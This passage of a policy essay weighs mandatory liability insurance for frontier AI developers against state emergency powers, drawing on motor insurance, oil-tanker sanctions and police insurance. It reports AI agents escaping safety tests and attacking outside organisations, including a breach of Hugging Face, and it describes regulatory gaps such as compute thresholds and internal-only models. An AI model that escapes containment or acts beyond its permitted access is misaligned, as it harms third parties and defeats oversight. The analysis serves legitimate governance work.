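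The council can't count uninsured drivers directly, so it compares how often people claim for injuries caused by uninsured drivers with how often they claim for injuries caused by insured ones. If there are 15 claims of the first kind for every 100 of the second, it estimates that about 15% of drivers are uninsured. The estimate would be too high if uninsured drivers crashed more often than insured ones.

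Compliance varies widely between states. The Insurance Research Council's *14 Percent of U.S. Drivers Were Uninsured in 2022, IRC Estimates* (2023) gives uninsured rates ranging from 5.9% in Wyoming to 24.9% in New Mexico and 25.2% in the District of Columbia, all of which require insurance. Virginia once let drivers pay a $500 annual fee instead of buying insurance, yet only 9.9% of its drivers were uninsured, compared with 23.7% in Mississippi, where insurance was compulsory (Texas Department of Insurance, 2018). Incomes and premiums probably affect compliance more than the wording of the law does.

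Fines are a weak deterrent when drivers are unlikely to get caught. Suppose insurance costs $1,500 a year, the fine for driving without it is $500, and police catch one uninsured driver in ten each year. The expected fine is only $50 a year. The state would have to raise the fine to $15,000 for the expected fine to equal the premium, and many uninsured drivers couldn't pay that. Shavell's judgment-proof problem therefore weakens the penalty for being uninsured as well as the threat of a lawsuit.

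Many states ask for proof of insurance when an owner registers a car, but the owner can cancel the policy the next month. Some states check registrations against insurers' electronic records throughout the year. There is little evidence that this works. New Mexico has used such a database for years and still has one of the highest uninsured rates in the country, though the rate might have been higher without it. States with many uninsured drivers also have the most reason to adopt these systems, so a simple comparison between states could make an effective system look ineffective.

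Cheaper insurance may do more to raise compliance. Michigan Public's *Number of uninsured drivers in Michigan declines, report finds* (2024) reports that the number of uninsured drivers fell by roughly 6% between 2020 and 2022, after the state allowed drivers to choose less cover for their own injuries. The national share barely changed over those years, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall. But Michigan increased compliance by reducing the cover drivers had to buy.

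Insured drivers pay much of the cost of evasion. Claims for injuries caused by uninsured motorists came to $2.6 billion in 2012, and insurers passed the cost on through higher premiums, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Look to Reduce Ranks of Uninsured Drivers*.

### What made enforcement work

The ban on insuring Iranian oil was easy to apply because a few clubs covered most of the world's ships and were subject to European law. The clubs were also well known, so a port official could recognise their certificates. Ro Marine could sell worthless papers partly because checking an unfamiliar insurer takes more work. In motoring, a state has to track millions of policies from many insurers, and any policy may lapse from one month to the next.

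Enforcement also needs a point where the firm or driver has to stop and can be made to show proof of insurance. A tanker earns nothing until it unloads, and the terminal can demand that proof first. But a tanker passing through Danish waters on its way to India needs nothing from Denmark. A driver has to deal with the registration office once a year, but can otherwise avoid a check until the police stop the car or there is a crash.

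Officials at that checkpoint must be willing to turn business away, which can be expensive for their own side. In April 2026 the EU created a legal basis for banning maritime services for Russian oil regardless of the oil's price, but it won't impose the ban unless the G7 and the other countries behind the price cap agree. The oil shortage caused by the fighting around Hormuz has made governments wary of removing Russian supplies as well. Greece held up another round of sanctions in June because it feared they would destroy a Greek company whose ships carry Russian gas.

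The clubs and the pollution treaty were much the same in 2022 as they had been in 2012. The biggest difference was that Russia could find enough ships and customers outside the system. Between December 2022 and August 2026, China bought 50% of Russia's crude exports and India bought 37%. Because both countries still admitted its tankers, Russia could sell most of its crude without access to Western ports.

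## How AI developers could operate outside the requirement

An AI developer depends less on other people's permission than Russia's shadow fleet does, since the fleet still needs ports that will accept its oil. The developer can use a model internally before any customer, bank or regulator sees it. This may also be legal, because a requirement has to define which models and companies it covers and which insurance policies satisfy it, and a developer can fall outside those definitions without trying to.

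### Capable models below the threshold

The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to an executive order by President Biden. The EU uses lower thresholds and can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

Counting training operations is attractive because a developer can do it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but the count has become a poor guide to ability. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring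 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had still used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026).

Developers could operate outside the requirement largely because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even without slowing its research. The law firm Cravath points to *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers and gets powerful abilities with a fraction of the computing. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year and better methods cut that by two-thirds annually. Next year it would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is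 below a threshold of 10²⁶.

Officials could do little about this under the US House of Representatives bill. It lets the Under Secretary "increase" the threshold by regulation but grants no express power to lower it, and the review every two years is only to decide "whether an increase is warranted". The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan also mentions only increases. The bill does tell the Under Secretary to pick the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking more efficient algorithms and hardware into account, and greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower the threshold. An official might argue that this duty implies a power to lower it. But a developer would have a strong counterargument, so Congress would probably have to amend the law.

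Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10²⁶ operations, in which case Anthropic would count as a frontier developer. However, several of the bill's duties apply only to individual models above that threshold. A developer must publish a report when it deploys such a model, and must report a loss of control only if such a model is involved. Anthropic could therefore release a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing a report on it. A company that never crossed 10²⁶ would have no duties under the bill, even if it spent $20 billion, because the revenue and spending tests apply only to developers that have crossed it.

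California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes this gap to the law's reliance on the threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also says Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he may not know the whole reason. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach.

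The threshold gap therefore already exists, and I expect it to widen if the threshold stays the same. One fix is to lower the threshold. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would still cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Cutting the threshold tenfold would thus burden few small firms, as long as the financial test stayed in place.

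Any fixed number will become outdated, though. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* does not limit the department to recommending increases. The legislature would still have to act for the definitions to change.

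OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that those later stages can add much ability without changing the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, where o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. The companies also measure loss on different text, so a legal limit would need a shared test.

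The requirement would be harder to avoid if it used spending to determine which companies it applies to and then covered everything they build. Weil's policy covering all of a developer's operations would work this way. It would remove the incentive to keep any one model just below a threshold, and spending is harder to misstate than a training figure that developers keep secret from their rivals.

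### Models that stay inside the company

Developers already use their strongest models only internally. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November.

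A rule that applies only at release would miss all of these. The FRONTIER Act would do better by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless officials agreed to another schedule. For the largest developers, an IVO would also examine internal use. But the public would get no report on an internal model, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. And at the current pace, a developer could finish a model, use it to help build the next one and replace it before the summary was due.

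Outside assessors who gain access to an AI company can't always tell the public what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list what it had to leave out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies, and offers three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how computing power is allocated.

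In November, a panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the practice, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An insurance mandate could use the same timing by suspending cover for a new model until the insurer had reviewed it.

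Internal use seems to be the most serious gap because it involves the most capable models and neither customers nor app stores can notice it. The Hugging Face breach also began with internal testing.

### Foreign developers and downloadable models

A developer could also move, though this is unlikely in the short term for the biggest American companies. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they couldn't move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can, with some limits, apply to companies that only do business there. Over several years, a company might open new laboratories elsewhere. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) considered a proposed state commission on frontier AI and found it uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment decisions in response.

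Developers that were never in the United States are a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or bank accounts. If the company publishes its model's weights, Americans can also run the model without buying anything from the company.

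Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came from the Chinese company Z.ai. If that lag holds, a dangerous hacking ability that an insurer or certifier restricts today will be freely available before a one-year policy expires. A requirement would give defenders a useful few months to fix their software, but it wouldn't stop the ability from spreading.

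An American developer could release weights as well. The FRONTIER Act treats this as a substantial modification, so the developer of a model above the threshold would have to publish a new report. After release, an insurer cannot withdraw the copies other people hold. California's panel acknowledged that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Checks on open weights therefore have to come before release, and the developer's insurance would have to cover harm from copies the developer no longer controls.

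### Insurance that exists only on paper

A developer could meet a poorly drafted insurance requirement by using a captive, an insurer that it owns itself. No outsider with money at risk would then examine the developer. If the captive promised $2 billion in coverage but held only $50 million, it could also pay victims of a large accident very little of what it had promised. Large technology companies already own captives, so developers are likely to use them wherever the law permits it.

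Trout would bar pure captives, but a developer could still use one indirectly. Commercial insurers sometimes *front* for a captive, issuing the policy and then passing nearly all the risk back to it through reinsurance. An insurer that kept 2% of a $2 billion policy would have $40 million at stake, and the developer's own group would carry the other $1.96 billion. A mandate should therefore specify how much of the loss companies the developer doesn't own must bear after reinsurance.

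A weak outside insurer is less likely to go unnoticed in frontier AI than in shipping, because there would be perhaps five policies to check. One official could call each insurer and read its accounts. The bigger danger is that no strong insurer will want the business and legislators will then relax the financial standard so that developers can comply.

Exclusions are the most likely gap in the requirement, because insurers already exclude the risks it is meant to cover. A policy's conditions can also leave accidents uncovered. If a policy required the developer to keep its safeguards on, the insurer might refuse to pay for an accident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test with them off. The law could prescribe the policy's wording and make the insurer pay victims first, then recover the money from a developer that broke the conditions. Legislators can close this gap more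 easily than the others, but each exclusion they forbid will make the policy harder to buy.

### Who could ask for proof?

Oil terminals enforced tanker insurance because ships had to stop there. AI has several possible checkpoints, none of which every developer has to pass.

| Checkpoint | What it can reveal | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Developers with their own data centres |
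| Chip makers | Who buys chips in large numbers | Later buyers, and what anyone does with the chips |
| Business customers | Whether a supplier has a certificate and insurance | Internal models and free downloads |
| Public procurement | Whatever the contract requires a supplier to disclose | Developers that don't sell to governments |
| App stores | Which company is behind a consumer app | Websites, direct sales to businesses and internal models |
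| Investors | A company's finances and the risks it discloses | Developers funded by a parent company or a state |
| Public register | Which developers have filed | Developers that should have filed but haven't |

Cloud and chip companies are the most useful because they deal with a developer before training starts. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and even 10²⁵ would take about 2,900. No supplier would overlook an order of that size, but it might not know whether the customer was training one model, training several or answering users' questions. If a developer rented from three suppliers, each would see only part of the work.

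A large order for computing power also doesn't necessarily mean the customer is a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so clusters of this size will become more common. Google would be checking itself, since it runs its own data centres, and some cloud companies own stakes in the developers they supply.

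CSIS notes that California's failed SB 1047 would have put duties on computing providers, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. A modest duty on providers would require them to ask for proof of insurance or certification on orders above a certain size, and to tell the government if the customer had none. This would catch an unknown developer assembling a large cluster, but would do little about someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.

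Investors have a different advantage, because lying to them is dangerous for a developer. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, weeks before Amodei announced the delay publicly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that outsiders could see neither the original start date nor the new one. An investor could make proof of insurance a condition of funding, but it has little reason to require coverage for harm to third parties unless an accident would also reduce the value of its shares.

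The other checkpoints mainly affect products on sale. States could use procurement most freely, because the FRONTIER Act would not affect their own purchasing rules. A state that could no longer require every developer to hold a certificate might still refuse to buy from those without one. Websites that host model weights could ask for a certificate before publishing a new model, but the developer could put the files on a foreign site.

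A register would help all of these parties if it held the right information. The FRONTIER Act's public list would name the large developers that had registered, but it wouldn't have to show which models an IVO had assessed, who insured the company or when the policy expired. Adding those details would let a cloud company check a customer in minutes and make forged certificates like those Ro Marine sold easy to spot.

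### Visible companies and careless rivals

These concerns may seem too pessimistic for an industry with so few leaders. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now requires. Companies like these can't escape the requirement by changing their names and registering in another country, because they have famous executives, thousands of employees who might talk, and business customers who want enforceable contracts.

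This is a good answer to the fear that the largest developers will ignore a mandate, but a weaker one for internal use, because outsiders can know where a company's offices are without knowing how it is using its newest model. The number of leading developers may also grow. A single training run can cost far less than the research behind it, so a company that copies published methods or distils a rival's model might get close to the frontier without spending billions.

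The other worry is that strict rules would slow down careful developers and let careless ones overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, although evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year. Without an answer, opponents can use this argument to defeat any rule at any time.

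The worry is stronger when a rule delays developers than when it only costs them money. A $2 billion policy might cost $120–200 million a year, which shouldn't delay the largest developers much if they can find a seller. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. One such wait, if it delayed progress by its full length, would use up roughly a third to a half of the six-to-seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured in hacking ability. A wait for each new model could use up the rest, unless foreign developers slowed down too or depended on copying American models.

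Risk can also shift to companies in the same country that the requirement doesn't cover. A bank that finds an insured American model too expensive could download a foreign one and run it on its own servers. If that model causes harm, the bank may be the only company that victims can realistically sue, but a mandate limited to developers would not have required the bank to carry insurance.

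## What insurers can enforce and what only the state can

An insurer's power comes from a contract, so it is strongest over a firm that can't operate without insurance. An insurer can't enforce anything against a bank that downloads a foreign model and never asks for cover. A government can demand that bank's records, fine it or prosecute its managers, whether or not the bank is insured.

| | Insurer | State |
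|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A contract, and any law that requires cover | Legislation |
| Access to information | Whatever the customer agrees to show | Evidence it can compel, with penalties for refusal |
| Sanctions | Raise the price, set conditions, cancel, refuse a claim | Fine, prohibit, prosecute |
| Speed | Weeks or months to end a policy | Immediate for an emergency order, but often years for new rules |
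| Reach over the uninsured | None | Every firm the law covers |
| Appeal | Another insurer, or a lawsuit over the contract | A hearing, then the courts |
| Accountability | To its owners and to regulators who check its finances | To voters, legislators and judges |
| Who bears the cost of error | The insurer, up to the policy limit, then victims | The public if the state is too lenient, the firm if it is too strict |

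An insurer that wrongly approves a dangerous model has to pay claims, while an official who makes the same mistake may lose their job but doesn't owe the victims anything. Insurers also lose customers by being too strict, whereas an official can halt a harmless project at no cost to the government.

### Police departments that lost their insurance

The best example of insurers giving orders to a public body comes from American policing. Most small and medium-sized towns buy liability insurance that covers police misconduct, so their insurers pay when an officer uses unlawful force. In *An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct*, Rappaport (2016) reports interviewing 29 people in the industry by telephone, most of them senior, whom he found by asking early contacts to suggest others. He also went to conferences of police chiefs and municipal insurance pools. The interviews are good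 evidence of what insurers demand, but people who sell the insurance may overestimate how well those demands work.

Rappaport describes those demands in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Insurers help write police rules, subsidise simulators that train officers in the use of force, read internal files and join patrols. One insurer told him she sends staff to bars where officers drink, to listen to gossip. Some insurers press departments to retrain or dismiss officers who attract lawsuits, and departments have dismissed people of every rank up to chief.

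Insurers can enforce these demands because they can withdraw cover. In St. Ann, Missouri, a municipal insurance pool threatened to cancel the city's cover unless the police restricted car chases. The chief had defended the chases, but the city found that other cover would cost nearly twice as much, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *What if Police Departments Can't Get Insurance?*.

Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles, lost its insurance in 2010. Its police had faced 14 misconduct lawsuits in 2008, and California's attorney general later found a pattern of excessive force. The city's insurance pool first made cover conditional on a list of reforms. In June 2010 it gave less than a month's notice that it was ending the cover, citing two recent police shootings and the city's failure to hire a new manager (Insurance Journal, 2010). Maywood closed its police department and paid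 the county sheriff to take over. Towns in at least six other states have closed their police departments after losing insurance, according to *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* (Bayles, 2019).

The insurer no longer had to pay claims against Maywood's police, but it isn't clear that the city's residents gained. Violent crimes fell from 151 in 2009 to 88 in 2014, but many other things changed in those years, and the former police chief says residents complain of slower responses. By 2015 the sheriff's department was itself under a federal court settlement over its policing elsewhere in the county.

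Rappaport accepts that there are too few data to prove that insurance reduces misconduct claims (University of Chicago Law School, *John Rappaport on “How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police”*). A newer study, *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026), offers indirect evidence from Vallejo, California. In 2018 Vallejo left an insurance pool that had set contributions mainly by payroll. Under the cover it bought instead, its own claims cost it more. The study compared Vallejo with a weighted combination of other Californian police forces chosen to match its earlier record. After the switch, Vallejo's police solved about 30 more violent crimes a month than the comparison predicted, nearly double their earlier rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019.

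This suggests that the design of an insurance policy can change how a public body behaves. But the evidence comes from one city, solving crimes is not the same as avoiding misconduct, and Vallejo hired a risk manager at the same time. The study also compares two kinds of cover, so it can't show how an uninsured police force would have behaved.

Police insurers have the most reason to prevent misconduct that quickly leads to large claims, such as a shooting. They do worse with wrongful convictions, because people later cleared of a crime spend more than 13 years in prison on average, so the claim arrives long after the insurer set its price. Insurers also have little reason to prevent unlawful street searches, because victims can seldom win much money. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's files would resemble the shooting. If someone used a model to build a weapon years after downloading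 it, the case would be more like the wrongful conviction.

The largest American cities mostly go without this insurance, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The biggest AI developers are in a similar position, because they could pay most court judgments themselves. An insurer's threat to withdraw coverage might put pressure on a start-up, as it did on Maywood, but Alphabet could go without coverage unless the law required it.

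### When the insurer gets sued

Insurers that direct their customers' safety work risk being sued. Under American tort law, someone who takes on a safety task for another firm can owe a duty of care to strangers. If an insurer inspects a factory carelessly and people rely on the inspection, those hurt in a later accident may be able to sue the insurer as well as the factory. Some states protect workers' compensation insurers from such suits. In 2015, Kyle Logue, a law professor who has defended regulation by insurance, examined whether tort law should encourage insurers to regulate their customers.

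The risk matters because a policy limit doesn't cap what an insurer owes for its own negligence. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $2 billion policy and tells it which safeguards to use. The safeguards fail, and $10 billion of harm results. The insurer owes $2 billion under the policy, but victims could sue it for the other $8 billion by arguing that its advice was careless. An insurer that had only sent a questionnaire would be much harder to hold liable.

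Lawmakers could protect insurers that inspect in good faith, but too much protection would let them inspect badly. Weil's plan would hold insurers liable for false assessments. A law based on it would need to separate dishonest assessments from honest mistakes, because an insurer that could lose billions over a mistaken forecast might refuse to make one. The FRONTIER Act's protection for assessors wouldn't solve this, because it covers only licensed verification organisations. An insurer could hire one to do the testing, but might still be liable for the instructions it gave the developer.

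### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment through a two-stage process. The Secretary would have to find an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning one that is present or impending.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons, while a provisional order is in force |
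| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | The developer has already had a chance to request a hearing |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Court review | None until a final order, except for constitutional claims | Federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court there |

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but could appoint the hearing officer and would make the final decision. A court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that gives officials a good deal of latitude. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

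The Secretary could restrict only part of a project, for instance by allowing a model to run in a sealed laboratory but not on the internet. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Each order would have to state what would end it. The Secretary would have to send the order to Congress within three days and lift it once the danger had passed.

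No insurer or certifier can impose the penalties the bill would set for breaking an order. Fines could reach $10 million a day, ten times the bill's usual maximum, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The power would cover only models above the bill's computing threshold, and Anthropic has said that some of its frontier models fell below that level. It could not be used against a developer whose precautions are poor but whose model poses no imminent danger. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary refused to act, another agency could do so on those grounds only if Congress had passed a law that expressly referred to this section of the bill.

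### Europe's slower powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's August report, it can inspect a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, equal to 120 days of fines for breaking an American emergency order.

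The first test of these powers will probably concern agents that escaped from safety tests. The cases include OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three organisations after it reached the internet during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. It plans to open formal proceedings in December, though this could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

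The EU's AI Act may not apply to the breaches. It exempts some research, and lawyers dispute how far it reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Hugging Face breach also happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

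Any formal proceedings will begin about five months after that breach. An inquiry that slow can punish a company and change what it does next, but it can't stop an experiment that is going wrong. An insurer that had learned of the breach in July could have demanded tighter containment as soon as its policy allowed.

### A dangerous ability found during training

A hypothetical case shows how the powers of insurers and the state would work. A developer has used 6 × 10²⁵ of the 2 × 10²⁶ operations it plans to use to train a model. An outside assessor finds that the unfinished model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. Each day of delay would cost the developer $20 million. The developer pays $150 million a year for a $2 billion liability policy that no law requires it to have.

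An insurer acting alone could raise the premium by half, but the extra $75 million is less than the cost of four days' delay, so the developer would rather pay than pause. The insurer could instead insist on a pause and cancel the policy if the developer refused. It would probably have to give notice first, and would remain liable for accidents until the notice period ended. Once the policy ended, the developer could lawfully continue without insurance, and the insurer would lose its right to see what happened.

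A certifier acting alone could refuse a certificate, but the developer won't need one until it has something to sell. The refusal could hurt later sales, which might persuade a cautious developer to stop but wouldn't stop a determined one. If the contract kept the certifier's finding confidential, the grid's operators might not hear about it.

Now suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and the assessor is a licensed verification organisation that must refer imminent dangers to the Secretary. It makes a referral on day 3. On day 5 the Secretary serves a provisional order, without notice because the danger is urgent, and training has to stop. The developer requests a hearing on day 15, the last day allowed. The Secretary rules against it on day 45 and issues a final order on day 50, just before the provisional one lapses. The final order lasts until day 140 unless the Secretary renews it.

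Training would stop for 135 days, which would cost the developer $2.7 billion. The bill's section on emergency orders doesn't provide compensation if the assessor turns out to be wrong. The fine for ignoring the order would be only $10 million a day, half of what the developer would save by continuing to train, so the state would have to rely mainly on a court injunction and the threat of prison to enforce the order.

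The developer could also argue that the order was invalid because the model's training had not yet used 10²⁶ operations. The bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it *starts* training a model above that threshold, which suggests that it is meant to cover unfinished models. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing. A court might accept either reading, so Congress should settle the point before a case arises.

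The Secretary also depended on the assessor, because nobody in government would otherwise have known about the model. Even after the referral, the bill would allow the Secretary to do nothing.

### Could insurance do most of the enforcing?

Insurers could plausibly do most of the routine enforcement. An insurer can respond to a weak password policy or an overworked safety team by changing the premium or the conditions of cover, whereas emergency orders are for rare dangers. A government agency would need a large expert staff to supervise a developer this closely. Trout points out that insurers can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

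But much of an insurer's power over the largest developers would come from the state:

- Cancelling a policy stops a developer only if the law forbids uninsured work and officials enforce it.
- An insurer can insist on seeing the richest developers' internal models only if the law makes them buy a policy.
- A premium reflects harm to strangers only if courts make developers pay for that harm.
- A policy covers catastrophes reliably only if the law stops insurers from excluding them.

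The police cases partly support the claim that insurers can enforce without a mandate. Maywood closed its police department because it could not afford to operate without cover. But its insurer was worried about claims that victims could bring under public law, and the county sheriff was available to take over policing. If a frontier developer closed, its customers and engineers might move to a rival that took less care.

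Making insurance the main means of enforcement would therefore be a mistake if it left the state without its own power to stop a model. In the invented case, if the insurer thought there was a 1% chance of losing its full $2 billion, its expected loss would be $20 million. It might reasonably keep the customer and charge more, however much a blackout would cost the public.

### Who holds the power to stop

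Most of the proposals combine private assessment with some public power, but they differ on who makes the final decision. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system in a particular place. The system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, human control and ease of auditing, and its lowest score would have to reach a threshold set by the authorities. This works only if a high score for risk means a safer system. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate automatically, and the issuer could revoke it after an accident.

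| Design | Who could stop a developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's or Trout's insurance mandate | The insurer, by withdrawing cover, with officials to enforce the ban on uninsured work | The insurer considers mainly its own losses |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | It requires an imminent catastrophe and a model above the computing threshold |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge may have to weigh technical evidence in a hurry |
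| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency, through changes it requires before release | Release can go ahead if the agency misses its deadline |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by restricting market access | The research exemption may protect internal testing |
| Saparning's certificate | The certificate's issuer, if the law requires a certificate | It controls deployment, not training |

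Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers better against a careless or politically motivated order, but it would take longer. The FRONTIER Act puts speed first and leaves most court review until after the final order. A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

An insurance mandate could operate alongside any of these powers. Rappaport suggests a *soft mandate* for large cities, which would have to buy insurance or prove that they had adequate safety programmes of their own. A similar rule for the richest AI developers would avoid forcing a company to buy cover that nobody sells. But officials would then have to judge the safety programmes themselves, a job that supporters of compulsory insurance hoped to give to insurers.

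A mandate should also require insurers to tell the government promptly when they cancel a policy or demand a pause because a model looks dangerous. Otherwise the developer could look for a less demanding insurer while officials knew nothing about the problem. But developers might tell their insurers less if they knew that insurers might report problems to the Secretary of Commerce, so the law would also have to guarantee insurers access to models and records, and penalise developers that withheld them.
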